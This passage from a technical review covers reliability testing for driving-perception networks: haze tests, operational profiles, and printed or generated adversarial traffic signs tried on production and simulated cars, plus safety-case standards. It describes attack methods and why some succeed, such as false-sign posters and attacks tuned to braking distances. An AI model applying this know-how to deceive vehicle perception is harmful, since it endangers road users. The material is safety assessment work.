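A failure at level 0.6 is inside the domain if the sign is 80 metres away, which corresponds to a range of 262 metres, but outside it if the sign is 20 metres away, which corresponds to a range of 65 metres. DeepCert's formula does not include distance, so sorting its results this way requires someone to supply the distance, for example by working it out from the sign's size in the picture.

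By the same conversion, if the misread truck were 80 metres away, the failure that the search reported would require fog with a visibility of about 530 metres. The failure it missed would require only a light haze with a visibility of about 3.2 kilometres, which is much more common. A budget of 8/255 corresponds to a visibility of 7.5 kilometres.

All these figures hold only if pixel values are proportional to light. Many image files store brightness on a curved scale, on which a value of 0.5 stands for about 21% of full brightness. If a tester applies white haze at level 0.5 to such a file, black digits end up as bright as they would be in fog that removes only 21% of their light. For digits 80 metres away, that fog has a visual range of about one kilometre instead of 346 metres. Converting the file to a linear scale before adding the haze avoids the problem.

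Another error, harder to remove, is that DeepCert applies the same haze to the whole picture, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. In fog that halves the light every 80 metres, the road surface 10 metres ahead keeps 92% of its light, and trees 300 metres away keep 7%. A uniform haze that halves the light leaves both at 50%. This matters little for a close crop of a flat sign, because the whole sign is at nearly the same distance. For a system that must first find the sign in a street scene, uniform haze gives the wrong contrast between the sign and its background. A tester can correct this by setting the haze at each pixel according to distance, then check the result against photographs of a real sign in fog, taken beside an instrument that measures how much light the air lets through.

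### How often a failure will occur

An in-domain failure can be so rare that nobody will ever encounter it. Test results also depend on the mix of inputs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so accuracy on randomly taken pictures there would be 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but neither used an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

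Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, apply the same idea to adversarial examples. They call an adversarial example operational if it is relatively likely to occur in use. This is stricter than requiring it to look natural, since a natural scene may occur only once in a century. They note that in some conventional software systems, about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear, and argue that a limited testing budget should not be spent on finding such bugs. Their definition does not cover attackers, who choose rare inputs on purpose.

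The paper is a research plan without experiments. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) carried out part of it in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*. They estimated how typical each picture is, chose typical pictures near which the network seemed fragile, and searched around those for adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, their starting pictures had about 12 times the estimated probability density of randomly chosen ones. Two popular methods that pick pictures a network is likely to get wrong chose ones with about half the density of random choices, which suggests that looking only for errors leads testers towards unusual pictures.

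But the examples still come from altering pixels. Huang and colleagues rate an alteration by how little it changes the picture, so their search favours noise that people don't notice. Since no camera would add such noise, the method picks realistic starting points but does not find operational adversarial examples in the full sense.

### Adding up cells

To estimate how reliable a classifier will be in use, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, divide the space of inputs into small cells. The probability of misclassifying the next input is then

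λ = p₁·λ₁ + p₂·λ₂ + …

where pᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong.

Suppose the classifier fails on 40% of the inputs in a cell whose probability is one in a million. That cell adds 0.4 errors per million inputs to the total. A cell with probability 0.1 and a failure rate of 2% adds 2,000 errors per million, which is 5,000 times as many. A tester who ranked the cells by failure rate would start with the cell that adds fewer errors. The tester can also restrict the total to dangerous errors, such as reading a red light as green.

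Zhao and colleagues estimate the terms as follows:

1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each cell should have a single right answer.
2. Estimate each cell's probability by placing a smooth bump on every data point and adding up the bumps.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the classifier's errors.
4. Multiply and add.

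They tried this on three artificial sets of points in a square, where they could examine every cell, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they examined only the most probable cells.

| Data | Error on the test set | Average failure rate, all cells equal | Failure rate weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
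| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the main example, weighting raises the failure rate because the boundary between the classes runs through the most crowded part of the square. It is more worrying that the weighted rate and the test error differ by a factor of almost ten for the sparse points. The method assumes that the data are a random sample from operation. If they are, the test error already estimates λ, and the two figures should roughly agree unless the test set is tiny.

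Two of the steps could lower the estimate. Many cells contain no data, and Zhao and colleagues treat the classifier's majority answer in those cells as correct, so a cell where it is always wrong counts as error-free. The bumps are also wide, at 0.2 in a square of side 1 for the main example, which spreads probability away from the crowded boundary. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 the estimate exceeds the test error, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to networks that are not robust. That is probably part of the reason, but their tests there use pictures redrawn from a compressed code with random noise added, and a network may fail on such pictures without failing on pictures from a camera.

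Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method to robots in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel, and another was a real ground robot that detects five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate for the underwater vehicle. For the ground robot, it cut average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make a system less reliable overall. A measure must count ordinary inputs as well as altered ones to show this trade-off.

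### Density in high dimensions

The probability of a cell is the hardest quantity to estimate. If the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image were divided into only ten intervals, there would be 10³⁰⁷² cells. Dong and colleagues note that most cells will stay empty because few of them correspond to physically plausible images.

Both teams therefore use a variational autoencoder (VAE) to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, and estimate density over those numbers. For the underwater vehicle, the VAE reduces 196,608 pixel values to 8 numbers. Dividing each of 8 numbers into ten intervals still gives 100 million cells, and the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 could occupy at most 0.05% of them. The smooth bumps fill in the remaining cells, so most of the density estimate is interpolation.

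Compression also discards information that the network may use. Huang and colleagues grouped compressed pictures into clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the real classes, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.57 for handwritten digits and 0.11 for CIFAR-10. Eight numbers that barely separate the CIFAR-10 classes are unlikely to preserve the fine texture on which a classifier may depend. Two pictures can then count as equally probable even though one contains a pattern that never occurs in operation.

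Zhao and colleagues assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, which amounts to adding random noise to every pixel. Real variation within a cell, such as a slight change of light, affects many pixels together. They acknowledge this and suggest replacing the assumption where better evidence exists. Until someone does, the method weights scenes by how often they occur but tests each scene with variations that mostly do not occur in practice.

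### Probabilities for conditions people can name

Wiesbrock assigns probabilities to conditions that people can name instead of working in pixel space. The method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the domain and their properties. For an automatic train, these include the type of line, the signals, the weather and the time of day. Each combination of properties forms a class with its own probability.

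Such a table has too many combinations for anyone to fill in by hand. Frequencies of single conditions are much easier to find, but they don't determine how often conditions occur together. Suppose fog is present for 4% of driving time and darkness for 30%. If they were independent, they would coincide 1.2% of the time, but the same two figures allow anything from 0% to 4%. Independence is a poor assumption here because fog is more common in the early morning than at midday.

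In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller supplies the frequencies of each operating condition separately and a rough rule that links the conditions, such as "no snow in warm weather" or a curve of temperature over the day. An algorithm then finds the joint distribution that preserves these frequencies and stays as close as possible to the rule, and another setting adds scatter. The result is an informed guess, since many other joint distributions fit the same frequencies. A developer can check it against weather records and vary the scatter to see how much the estimated failure rate changes.

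With such a model, testers can reuse old test results. The first tester above can weight dogs by 3/7 and cats by 4/7 and recover the right accuracy of 90.7%. This estimate is less precise because it relies on only 100 dogs. Its 95% margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 1,000 animals in the right proportions. Weighting would not work if the tester had photographed no dogs.

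The model also shows how many tests a claim requires. For a small failure rate p, measured to within d with 95% confidence, Wiesbrock gives

n ≥ (1.96/d)² × p

Measuring a rate of about one in 1,000 to within half its value takes about 15,400 randomly drawn tests, and measuring a rate of one in a million with the same relative precision takes 15.4 million. Wiesbrock therefore recommends combining the method with simulation, which again raises the question of whether the simulated pictures are realistic.

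A system can also meet its target on average while failing too often for one group. Wiesbrock describes a train that may miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. Suppose it misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the train roughly meets the target on average but misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate. The remedy is to set a separate target for each group. Similarly, a sign reader that does well on average but badly at dusk needs a separate target for dusk.

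### Deriving the domain from records

All these methods need someone to have defined the domain. For complex systems that can be difficult, and Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recorded data instead. Each recorded situation is a point whose coordinates are quantities such as speed and altitude. Around each point they place a bump αᵢ that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. A new situation x belongs to the domain to the degree

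α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))·(1 − α₂(x))·…

If two nearby records have bumps of heights 0.6 and 0.5 at x, the degree is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The situation counts as inside if the degree reaches a threshold, which is set so that only a chosen share of genuine situations, such as 10%, falls outside.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose true domain was known. More than 99% of the situations that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But it recognised only 59–63% of the in-domain situations for the vertical part and 46–66% for the horizontal part, depending on the threshold, because the records did not cover large regions of the domain. The method also handles holes in the domain much better than a single boundary drawn around all the data. For a region deliberately left out, such a boundary wrongly included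 55% of the points, compared with 4% for the new method.

The method can be inaccurate even with only a few variables. In an artificial domain with five dimensions and sparse data, the region it found at a fixed threshold overlapped with the true one by at most 3% under the default scaling rule and by up to 59% under another. A picture has thousands of dimensions, so the method is suited to describing conditions such as altitude and speed rather than the appearance of a street.

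The result is also not an operational profile, because Christensen and colleagues merge repeated visits to the same situation, so one recorded 1,000 times shapes the domain no more than one recorded once. They stress that the method shows where data exist, not where operation is safe. The domain includes any recorded situation, even a dangerous one, and excludes harmless ones that nobody recorded. An ODD is supposed to state what the designers promise. If they derive it from the data they happened to collect, every gap in their testing becomes an exclusion, which is acceptable only if the vehicle refuses to operate in the excluded conditions.

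### Conditions that change and variables nobody listed

An operational profile goes out of date even if the network stays the same. Suppose a sign reader fails on 2% of signs in fog and 0.1% in clear air. If 5% of its inputs are foggy, it fails on 0.195% overall, but in a winter month when 20% are foggy, it fails on 0.48%. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the profile continuously during operation and watching for sudden changes. This keeps the profile current but doesn't supply failure rates for new conditions, such as a redesigned sign or a different camera. Cappi and colleagues make the user responsible for checking that the sensors in service stay identical to those that collected the data.

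The calculation also treats successive inputs as independent. A car approaching a sign in fog takes dozens of pictures of it. If the classifier fails on one, it will probably fail on many of the others because the fog affects them all, so an error rate per picture can't be converted into a rate per sign by simple multiplication.

Unlisted variables are the most serious problem for every method here. Cappi and colleagues give the example of a collection in which all the cats are indoors next to a food bowl and all the dogs are outside on grass. A list of conditions that covered breed, colour and pose would look complete, but a classifier that had learned to detect food bowls would pass every test drawn from that collection. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing classes until the failure rate is the same throughout each one, but following it requires knowing what the failures depend on. A class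 such as "stop sign, dry road, clear daylight" may combine pictures with very different failure rates. Probes are one way to find the missing variables.

Recording ordinary drives at random captures variables that nobody listed, and in the right proportions. For example, the camera records dirt on the lens whether or not anyone thought of it. Rare conditions will still be missing. If something affects one picture in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that a random sample of 10,000 independent pictures will not contain it. Engineers who suspect that such a condition matters have to create it themselves and photograph the result.

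## Trials with altered signs and production vehicles

A printed sign is a realistic input because a car's own camera can photograph it. Researchers have attacked sign-reading networks with printed patterns since about 2017, and since 2019 several teams have driven production cars past such patterns. Some attacks failed on nearly every car, while others worked on nearly every drive. Following an attack from the image file to the brakes helps explain why the results differ.

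### From an image file to the brakes

An altered sign changes how a car drives only if the alteration survives all of these steps:

1. Someone enlarges the picture to the size of a real sign and prints it, which can erase very faint changes.
2. The car approaches, so the distance and angle keep changing, and sun, shade or headlights change the colours.
3. The camera blurs the scene slightly and records it with a limited number of pixels.
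4. An object detector, a network that finds and labels the objects in a scene, processes each new picture. The attack has to work on many pictures in a row.
5. A tracker links the detections from successive pictures. It keeps an object on its list for several pictures after the last detection, so a short gap has no effect.
6. The planner decides whether to brake. Once the car is too close to stop in time, a missed detection makes little difference.

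Distance alone removes a lot of detail from a camera's image of a sign. Suppose a camera 1,920 pixels wide covers an angle of 60 degrees. At 30 metres, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans about 42 pixels, and each pixel averages the light from a patch of the sign nearly 2 cm wide. At 10 metres, each patch is about 6 mm wide. A pattern of millimetre-sized dots would appear uniformly grey at both distances.

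In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) measured some of these losses by filming altered 40 km/h signs and running a detector on the footage. One attack, which aimed to make the detector give any wrong label, worked on about 90% of pictures during a sunny drive at 20 to 30 km/h. On a cloudy day, it worked on fewer than 20% of pictures taken from 25 to 30 metres away at an angle of 30 to 45 degrees. At night, reflected light covered the pattern, and the attack worked on fewer than 60% of pictures taken from straight ahead at 15 to 20 metres.

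### Early printed signs and the first production cars

*Robust Physical Perturbations*, an attack from 2018, is the best-known early example. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that the attack could make a classifier misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Later researchers tried laser light and shadows instead of stickers.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an early dispute over whether such attacks mattered. Some researchers had concluded that the attacks were not feasible because small changes of viewpoint often made them fail. Others responded by designing patterns to work on average over many simulated views, and printed full-size signs that fooled a research classifier.

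Morgulis and colleagues then tested a production car on a track. They showed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs on a television screen, filmed them from various angles, and kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in over 90% of views. They printed a hand-picked selection of these. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The 40% figure applies only to signs that had already passed two rounds of selection, and the successes include signs that froze the car's recognition system for about a minute.

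Jia and colleagues drove a 2021 model past two altered 40 km/h signs, and the display did not show the correct limit. They counted a missing limit as a success for the sign designed to go undetected, whereas Morgulis and colleagues counted any lack of response as a failure, so the two studies' success rates would not be comparable even if the cars were identical. Both trials recorded what the cars recognised, and neither showed a change in how they drove.

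### Stop signs in a complete driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether the best earlier attacks could make a car run a stop sign. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them. They then dropped detections in a simulator to match these results, while a complete driving system tracked the sign and controlled the car.

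The simulated car stopped every time at 25, 30 and 35 mph, although the most effective attack had a 71.2% success rate on the detector alone. The detection rates for that attack explain much of the gap:

| Distance | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
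| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is the average share of missed detections over nine distance ranges. In five of those ranges, the detector never found the unaltered sign either. By the same calculation, an ordinary stop sign would have a 66.4% "attack" success rate. The altered sign was harder to detect only within 10 metres, which is about the distance a car braking hard from 25 mph needs to stop, so the attack took effect too late to matter.

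Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances at which a missed detection could still keep the car from stopping. Across six combinations of attack and speed, with ten runs each, the car passed the stop line in an average of about 72% of runs, up from 0% before the redesign. The rates for individual combinations ranged from 10% to 100%.

The finding that the older attacks caused no violations is less certain than it looks. With gentler braking at 35 mph, one of them caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. Some of these violations may be due to the detector's short range rather than the attack. With gentler braking, the car needs about 36 metres to stop, and at that distance the detector found even an unaltered sign in only about a quarter of pictures. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*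 (2025), which used a different simulation, reports that several older attacks delayed braking enough for the car to pass the sign.

The simulation also dropped each detection independently, which favours the tracker. In one case, the detector missed 9.6% of pictures at the critical distance. If a tracker deletes an object after six misses in a row and the misses are independent, the chance of missing six given pictures in a row is less than one in a million. But real misses probably come in runs, as they do in fog, so a few seconds of glare could make the tracker delete the object.

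### Four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at a security conference in 2025, reports the largest trial on production cars. The researchers tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all made by brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, giving five functions to attack. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks, including the one by Jia and colleagues, and made each with two different detectors as stand-ins for the cars' unknown systems.

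Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that one reason is the way cars store signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Because one brief detection is enough for such a car to store a sign, an attack that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach, while a false sign needs to succeed only once.

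Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and that an attack succeeds on each stretch with probability x, independently of the others. The chance of hiding a real sign is xᵐ, and the chance of making the car store a false one is 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With five stretches:

| Success on each stretch | Hiding a real sign | Creating a false sign |
|---|---|---|
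| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to filmed signs, the estimated success of one hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even against the detector it was designed for. The formula again makes the strong assumption that success on one stretch is independent of success on the others. If success on one stretch makes success on the next more likely, hiding a sign is easier than the formula implies.

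Storing signs cannot explain all the failed attacks, because one car did not store signs and still resisted all six attacks on it. The car that two attacks fooled did store them. The other failures probably occurred because the attacks transferred poorly from the stand-in detectors to the cars.

The low test speed may also have protected the cars from attacks that hide the sign. As a sensible precaution, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, so an approach of 50 metres took about 22 seconds, compared with about 3 at 35 mph on a street. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide it for the whole approach 10% of the time at 5 mph and 73% of the time at 35 mph.

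### False signs

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to create false signs instead of hiding real ones. They used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or logos but that detectors label as traffic signs. They drove two production cars past the posters ten times for each combination of sign and position. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning on 97% of drives.

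The researchers tested the effect on driving only in simulation. A simulated car stopped for the new false stop-sign poster in all ten runs but never for the older ones. The detector recognised the new poster from 30 metres away but an older one only from about 15, which left the car too little time to react.

Of 121 people, 21% thought that a picture of the new poster contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. Most people therefore correctly judged that the poster contained no real sign. The posters are realistic inputs, but like optimised stickers, they will hardly ever appear without an attacker. This makes the 97% evidence about security, but almost no evidence about how often the cars would report false signs on ordinary drives.

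Other recent work adds less about production cars. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that links simulated attacks to five commercial models, including two Teslas, but gives no success rates. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested signs at various distances and angles, but the signs were printed on A4 paper. A sign 21 cm wide at 5 metres spans about as many pixels as a 75 cm sign at 18 metres, so the test distances do not apply directly to a road.

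### When component scores look too safe

So far, component scores have mostly made hiding attacks look more dangerous than they were. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that such scores can both overstate and understate the danger. They altered the live camera and lidar data of a full-size Volkswagen while it drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h. One driving system steered directly from camera pictures, and the other used lidar to detect obstacles and plan a path. The 72 alterations included artificial rain, blur and sensor noise. The tests showed how a physical car responded, although none of the alterations was designed to fool a particular network and some could not come from a real sensor.

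| Alteration | Effect on recorded data | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops in the camera picture | Average squared steering error 0.80 | Finished at the highest level |
| Filter that keeps only fine detail | Average squared steering error 0.10 | Collision at the highest level, after 96% of the route |
| Fewer lidar points | 74% of detections kept | Finished at the highest level |
| Isolated false lidar readings | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three levels |

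A test on recorded pictures scores each steering command separately, but on a street each command changes what the camera sees next, so small errors can build up. In the lidar system, parked cars briefly disappeared and reappeared, which an average of 96% does not show. These gaps seem to have kept the planner from settling on a path.

The 119 drives covered more than 50 alterations at up to five levels, so most results rest on a single drive, and some failures may have been due to chance. Even so, the mismatches are too frequent for recorded data to reliably identify dangerous alterations.

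### Overstated danger or the wrong attack

The stop-sign results may mean that component tests exaggerate the danger, because tracking, stored signs and braking distance keep most errors from affecting the car's behaviour. They may instead mean that the researchers used the wrong attacks, having optimised them for a detector's average score rather than for the moments when detection determines what the car does.

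The first reading is right about many of the attacks as published. A score of 71.2% means little when an unaltered sign would get 66.4%, and 28 failures in 30 combinations is a poor record. But these results don't show that the cars are safe from attack. The same kinds of attack caused frequent violations in simulation once their designers considered the whole system, and false signs worked on production cars almost every time. Even without the redesign, an older attack that used a patterned T-shirt to hide pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of the simulated runs by Wang, Luo and colleagues. I think the second reading is a better-supported account of what an attacker could do, although the evidence for dangerous driving still comes from simulation.

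A failed transfer to one vehicle is weak evidence of safety. Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The result also depends on which detector researchers use as a stand-in for the car's own when they make the attack. One attack hid the stop sign from the vulnerable car only when researchers made it with the first of two detectors, and a second attack worked only when they made it with the other. A tester who used only the failing version of each would have reported that this car resisted every attack.

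One model does not represent a whole brand, because different models may use different cameras or software. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands. They did not test one of those brands and named it only to keep the others anonymous.

An attack that fools one component does not by itself show a hazard. The detector may miss the sign only where a miss has no consequence, or the tracker may compensate for the missed detections. Even a wrong display in a production car causes harm only if the car acts on it or the driver believes it. The researchers in these trials recorded only what the production cars recognised, and none of the cars ran a stop sign or braked because of an altered sign. To show a hazard, a test has to measure how the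 vehicle moves, at realistic speeds and with an unaltered sign as a control.

### Patterns that survive a camera

These trials also give evidence about which features networks use. If a camera 30 metres from a sign averages the light over patches of a centimetre or two, an attack that works at that distance cannot depend on finer detail. Morgulis and colleagues found that their changes to a sign had to be fairly strong to survive resizing and printing, and they used only shades of grey so that the changes might pass for wear or sun damage. The features involved are therefore coarser than the invisible noise in the retraining experiments, and people can usually see the pattern even if it means nothing to them.

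Coarser patterns may also be less specific to one network. In a simulated comparison by Ma and colleagues, an older false sign optimised pixel by pixel fooled the detector it was optimised against in 98.6% of cases, but seven others in 0.5% to 20.4%. The new posters averaged 82.7% across the same eight detectors. Coarseness may not be the only reason, because the image generator used for the new posters had already learned what stop signs look like and could include cues that most detectors use.

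One of those cues is the word on the sign. In another set of generated posters, adding the word "STOP" raised the share of people who saw a real sign from 26% to 68%, and the detectors' average rate from 15.3% to 45.8%. People and detectors evidently both use this cue to some extent. When a detector responds to the word on a poster, its mistake is more like one a person would make in haste than like misreading invisible noise.

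Smoothing a pattern does not always strengthen it. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that without a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, patches become noisier and less robust in the physical world. But the measurements come from digital images, where removing the penalty clearly weakened the attack on one detector and made little difference to the other two. In the stop-sign study, adding such a penalty to one attack raised missed detections from 4% to 42% at 10 to 15 metres, but lowered them from 93% to 24% at 20 to 25 metres. A pattern has to be coarse enough for the camera to record, but beyond that, the best scale depends on the distance and the detector.

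When a poster causes an error, any of its coarse features, such as wording, colour or outline, could be responsible. To find out which, an experimenter could print versions that differ in only one of these and drive the same car past each of them, along with a plain board of the same size. If the car detects a stop sign on every red board, an ordinary advertisement could trigger the same error without any attacker.

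## Safety arguments: what an artificial test can support

Suppose a car mistakes every red advertising board it passes for a stop sign. Whether that makes it too dangerous to sell depends on how often it passes such boards, what it does in response and how many errors its maker allows. A safety case has to combine these factors, and a single test result supports one low-level claim in its argument.

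ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives carmakers guidance on AI in safety-related functions. It extends two older standards: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but not well enough. Because uses of AI in vehicles vary so much, it sets few detailed requirements and concentrates on how to build a safety argument for each project. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, which BSI published in January 2025, Hawkins of the University of York builds part of such an argument for a camera system that detects stop signs.

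### From missed signs to an accuracy threshold

The engineers first decide how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. They then estimate how many signs it will pass, and work out from its speed and brakes how early it has to see each one. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The detector must find stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames (single camera pictures) in which a sign is within 80 metres.
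- It must report a stop sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins combines these into one score that developers can compute, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The score rises when the detector finds more of the signs, raises fewer false alarms and draws its boxes more accurately. The detector has to reach 0.90 across these conditions:

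| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

A score of 0.90 doesn't guarantee that a detector meets the first requirement. A detector that finds stop signs in only 90% of frames still has an average precision of about 0.90 if it draws every box perfectly and never raises a false alarm. Hawkins says that developers must justify the threshold, but describes a check only for the position requirement.

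A percentage of frames can also hide a dangerous pattern of misses. At 30 mph, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, or 60 frames at ten frames per second. A detector that misses three frames on every approach scores 95%. A detector that detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame, and the twentieth in none, also scores 95%, but a car that relied on it would run one stop sign in twenty. The safety case therefore also needs to specify how many detections of each sign the car needs in order to stop, which Hawkins leaves to the system's architect.

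### Scenes, arrays and synthetic rain

Hawkins separates two kinds of input space. The semantic input space is the range of scenes in which the vehicle must operate safely. Developers describe this range with an operational design domain (ODD). The syntactic input space covers the format and characteristics of the data, such as image size and resolution.

An image can satisfy both descriptions without being realistic. A daylight photograph of a stop sign with adversarial noise added still shows a permitted scene in the right format, though no camera would produce it. To address this, Hawkins separately requires images to be representative of those from the vehicle's own camera. The pictures in the example came from a different camera on German roads, and Hawkins accepts them because the resolution is identical and the performance comparable. That may not be enough for a network that relies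 on faint patterns, since two similar cameras can leave different grain in a picture.

The data must also include samples of every viable combination of conditions. The table allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, though some may be impossible. The full collection has about 52,000 pictures in 43 classes, an average of roughly 1,200 per class, which is fewer than the 1,728 combinations.

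Hawkins fills gaps such as heavy rain with synthetic pictures, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple formulas for fog. People inspect a random sample of the AI-generated pictures. If they check 100 and find no faults, up to 3% of the whole set could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level.

The inspectors can also judge only what they can see. They would notice rain falling upward, but not a faint trace that the generator leaves in every picture and the detector learns to use. If the same generator also makes the verification pictures, which developers hold back for the final check, the detector could pass by relying on that trace. The remedy is to test on real photographs. Developers use synthetic rain because they have few of these, but even 50 would help. If the detector finds 95% of signs in synthetic rain but only 80% in real rain, the synthetic version is probably too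 easy.

### Hard but realistic test data

The York example follows AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine learning in autonomous systems. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full. Under AMLAS, people who did not develop the model assemble the verification data. They use an adversarial mindset to look for cases that are "problematic, but realistic" within the system's purpose, and include a disproportionate number of them. A half-hidden sign in fog and low light would be one such case.

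Invisible pixel noise fits this description poorly. Paterson and colleagues allow mathematical proofs that small input changes cannot alter a model's answer, but they warn that such measures can lose the semantic meaning that safety depends on. A developer who uses a proof must also justify that the proven property represents the intent of the safety requirement.

A test set full of hard cases does not measure how often the system will fail in use. To estimate that rate, an engineer has to weight the results by an operational profile.

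The York example also uses DeepCert's haze test, and the detector keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues, who present the same kind of plot as an illustration, add that the result supports the argument only if 0.5 is higher than the haze levels expected in normal operation.

If the ODD allows fog with an optical range as short as 200 metres, the conversion used earlier for DeepCert implies that the test covers the thickest permitted fog only for signs within about 46 metres. The York table doesn't show whether this is acceptable, because it describes fog only as low, medium or high. Hawkins mentions restricting the system to thinner fog as one remedy.

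*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard from ISO and IEC with the number 24029-3, addresses adversarial inputs and distinguishes robustness to unusual conditions inside a system's intended domain from robustness outside it. For a system that recognises the German spoken in Germany, background speech is a difficulty inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it.

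The draft places adversarial robustness inside the domain and suggests measuring it by the rate of misclassification under a fixed maximum perturbation, with attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Elsewhere, it describes test noise as representing disturbances that can realistically occur. The two passages are consistent only if an attacker can reach the pixels. A developer who reported the attack result as in-domain robustness, without showing that anyone could alter the camera's data, would be presenting a probe as a test. Voting at ISO closed on 28 April 2026, after which ISO still listed the document as a draft under development, so the wording may change.

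### The objection to a domain written for people

All these methods rely on an ODD that people wrote. Ryan and McDermid argue that relying on it too heavily will produce false confidence. A safety case holds only in its stated environment, so developers choose training data and tests to match it. But a network can fail in conditions that people would not list, as when a detector labelled street art as a bus. A system can therefore pass tests in every listed condition and still fail often in others.

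They contrast this with a machine that works within a temperature range. Engineers can design its parts for that range, and a simple sensor can tell when the machine has left it. No comparable sensor shows when a network has left the conditions in which it works. Ryan and McDermid cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The driving system had repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian and lost track of their path. They think tightening the ODD and collecting more data will, at best, "plug a few more holes".

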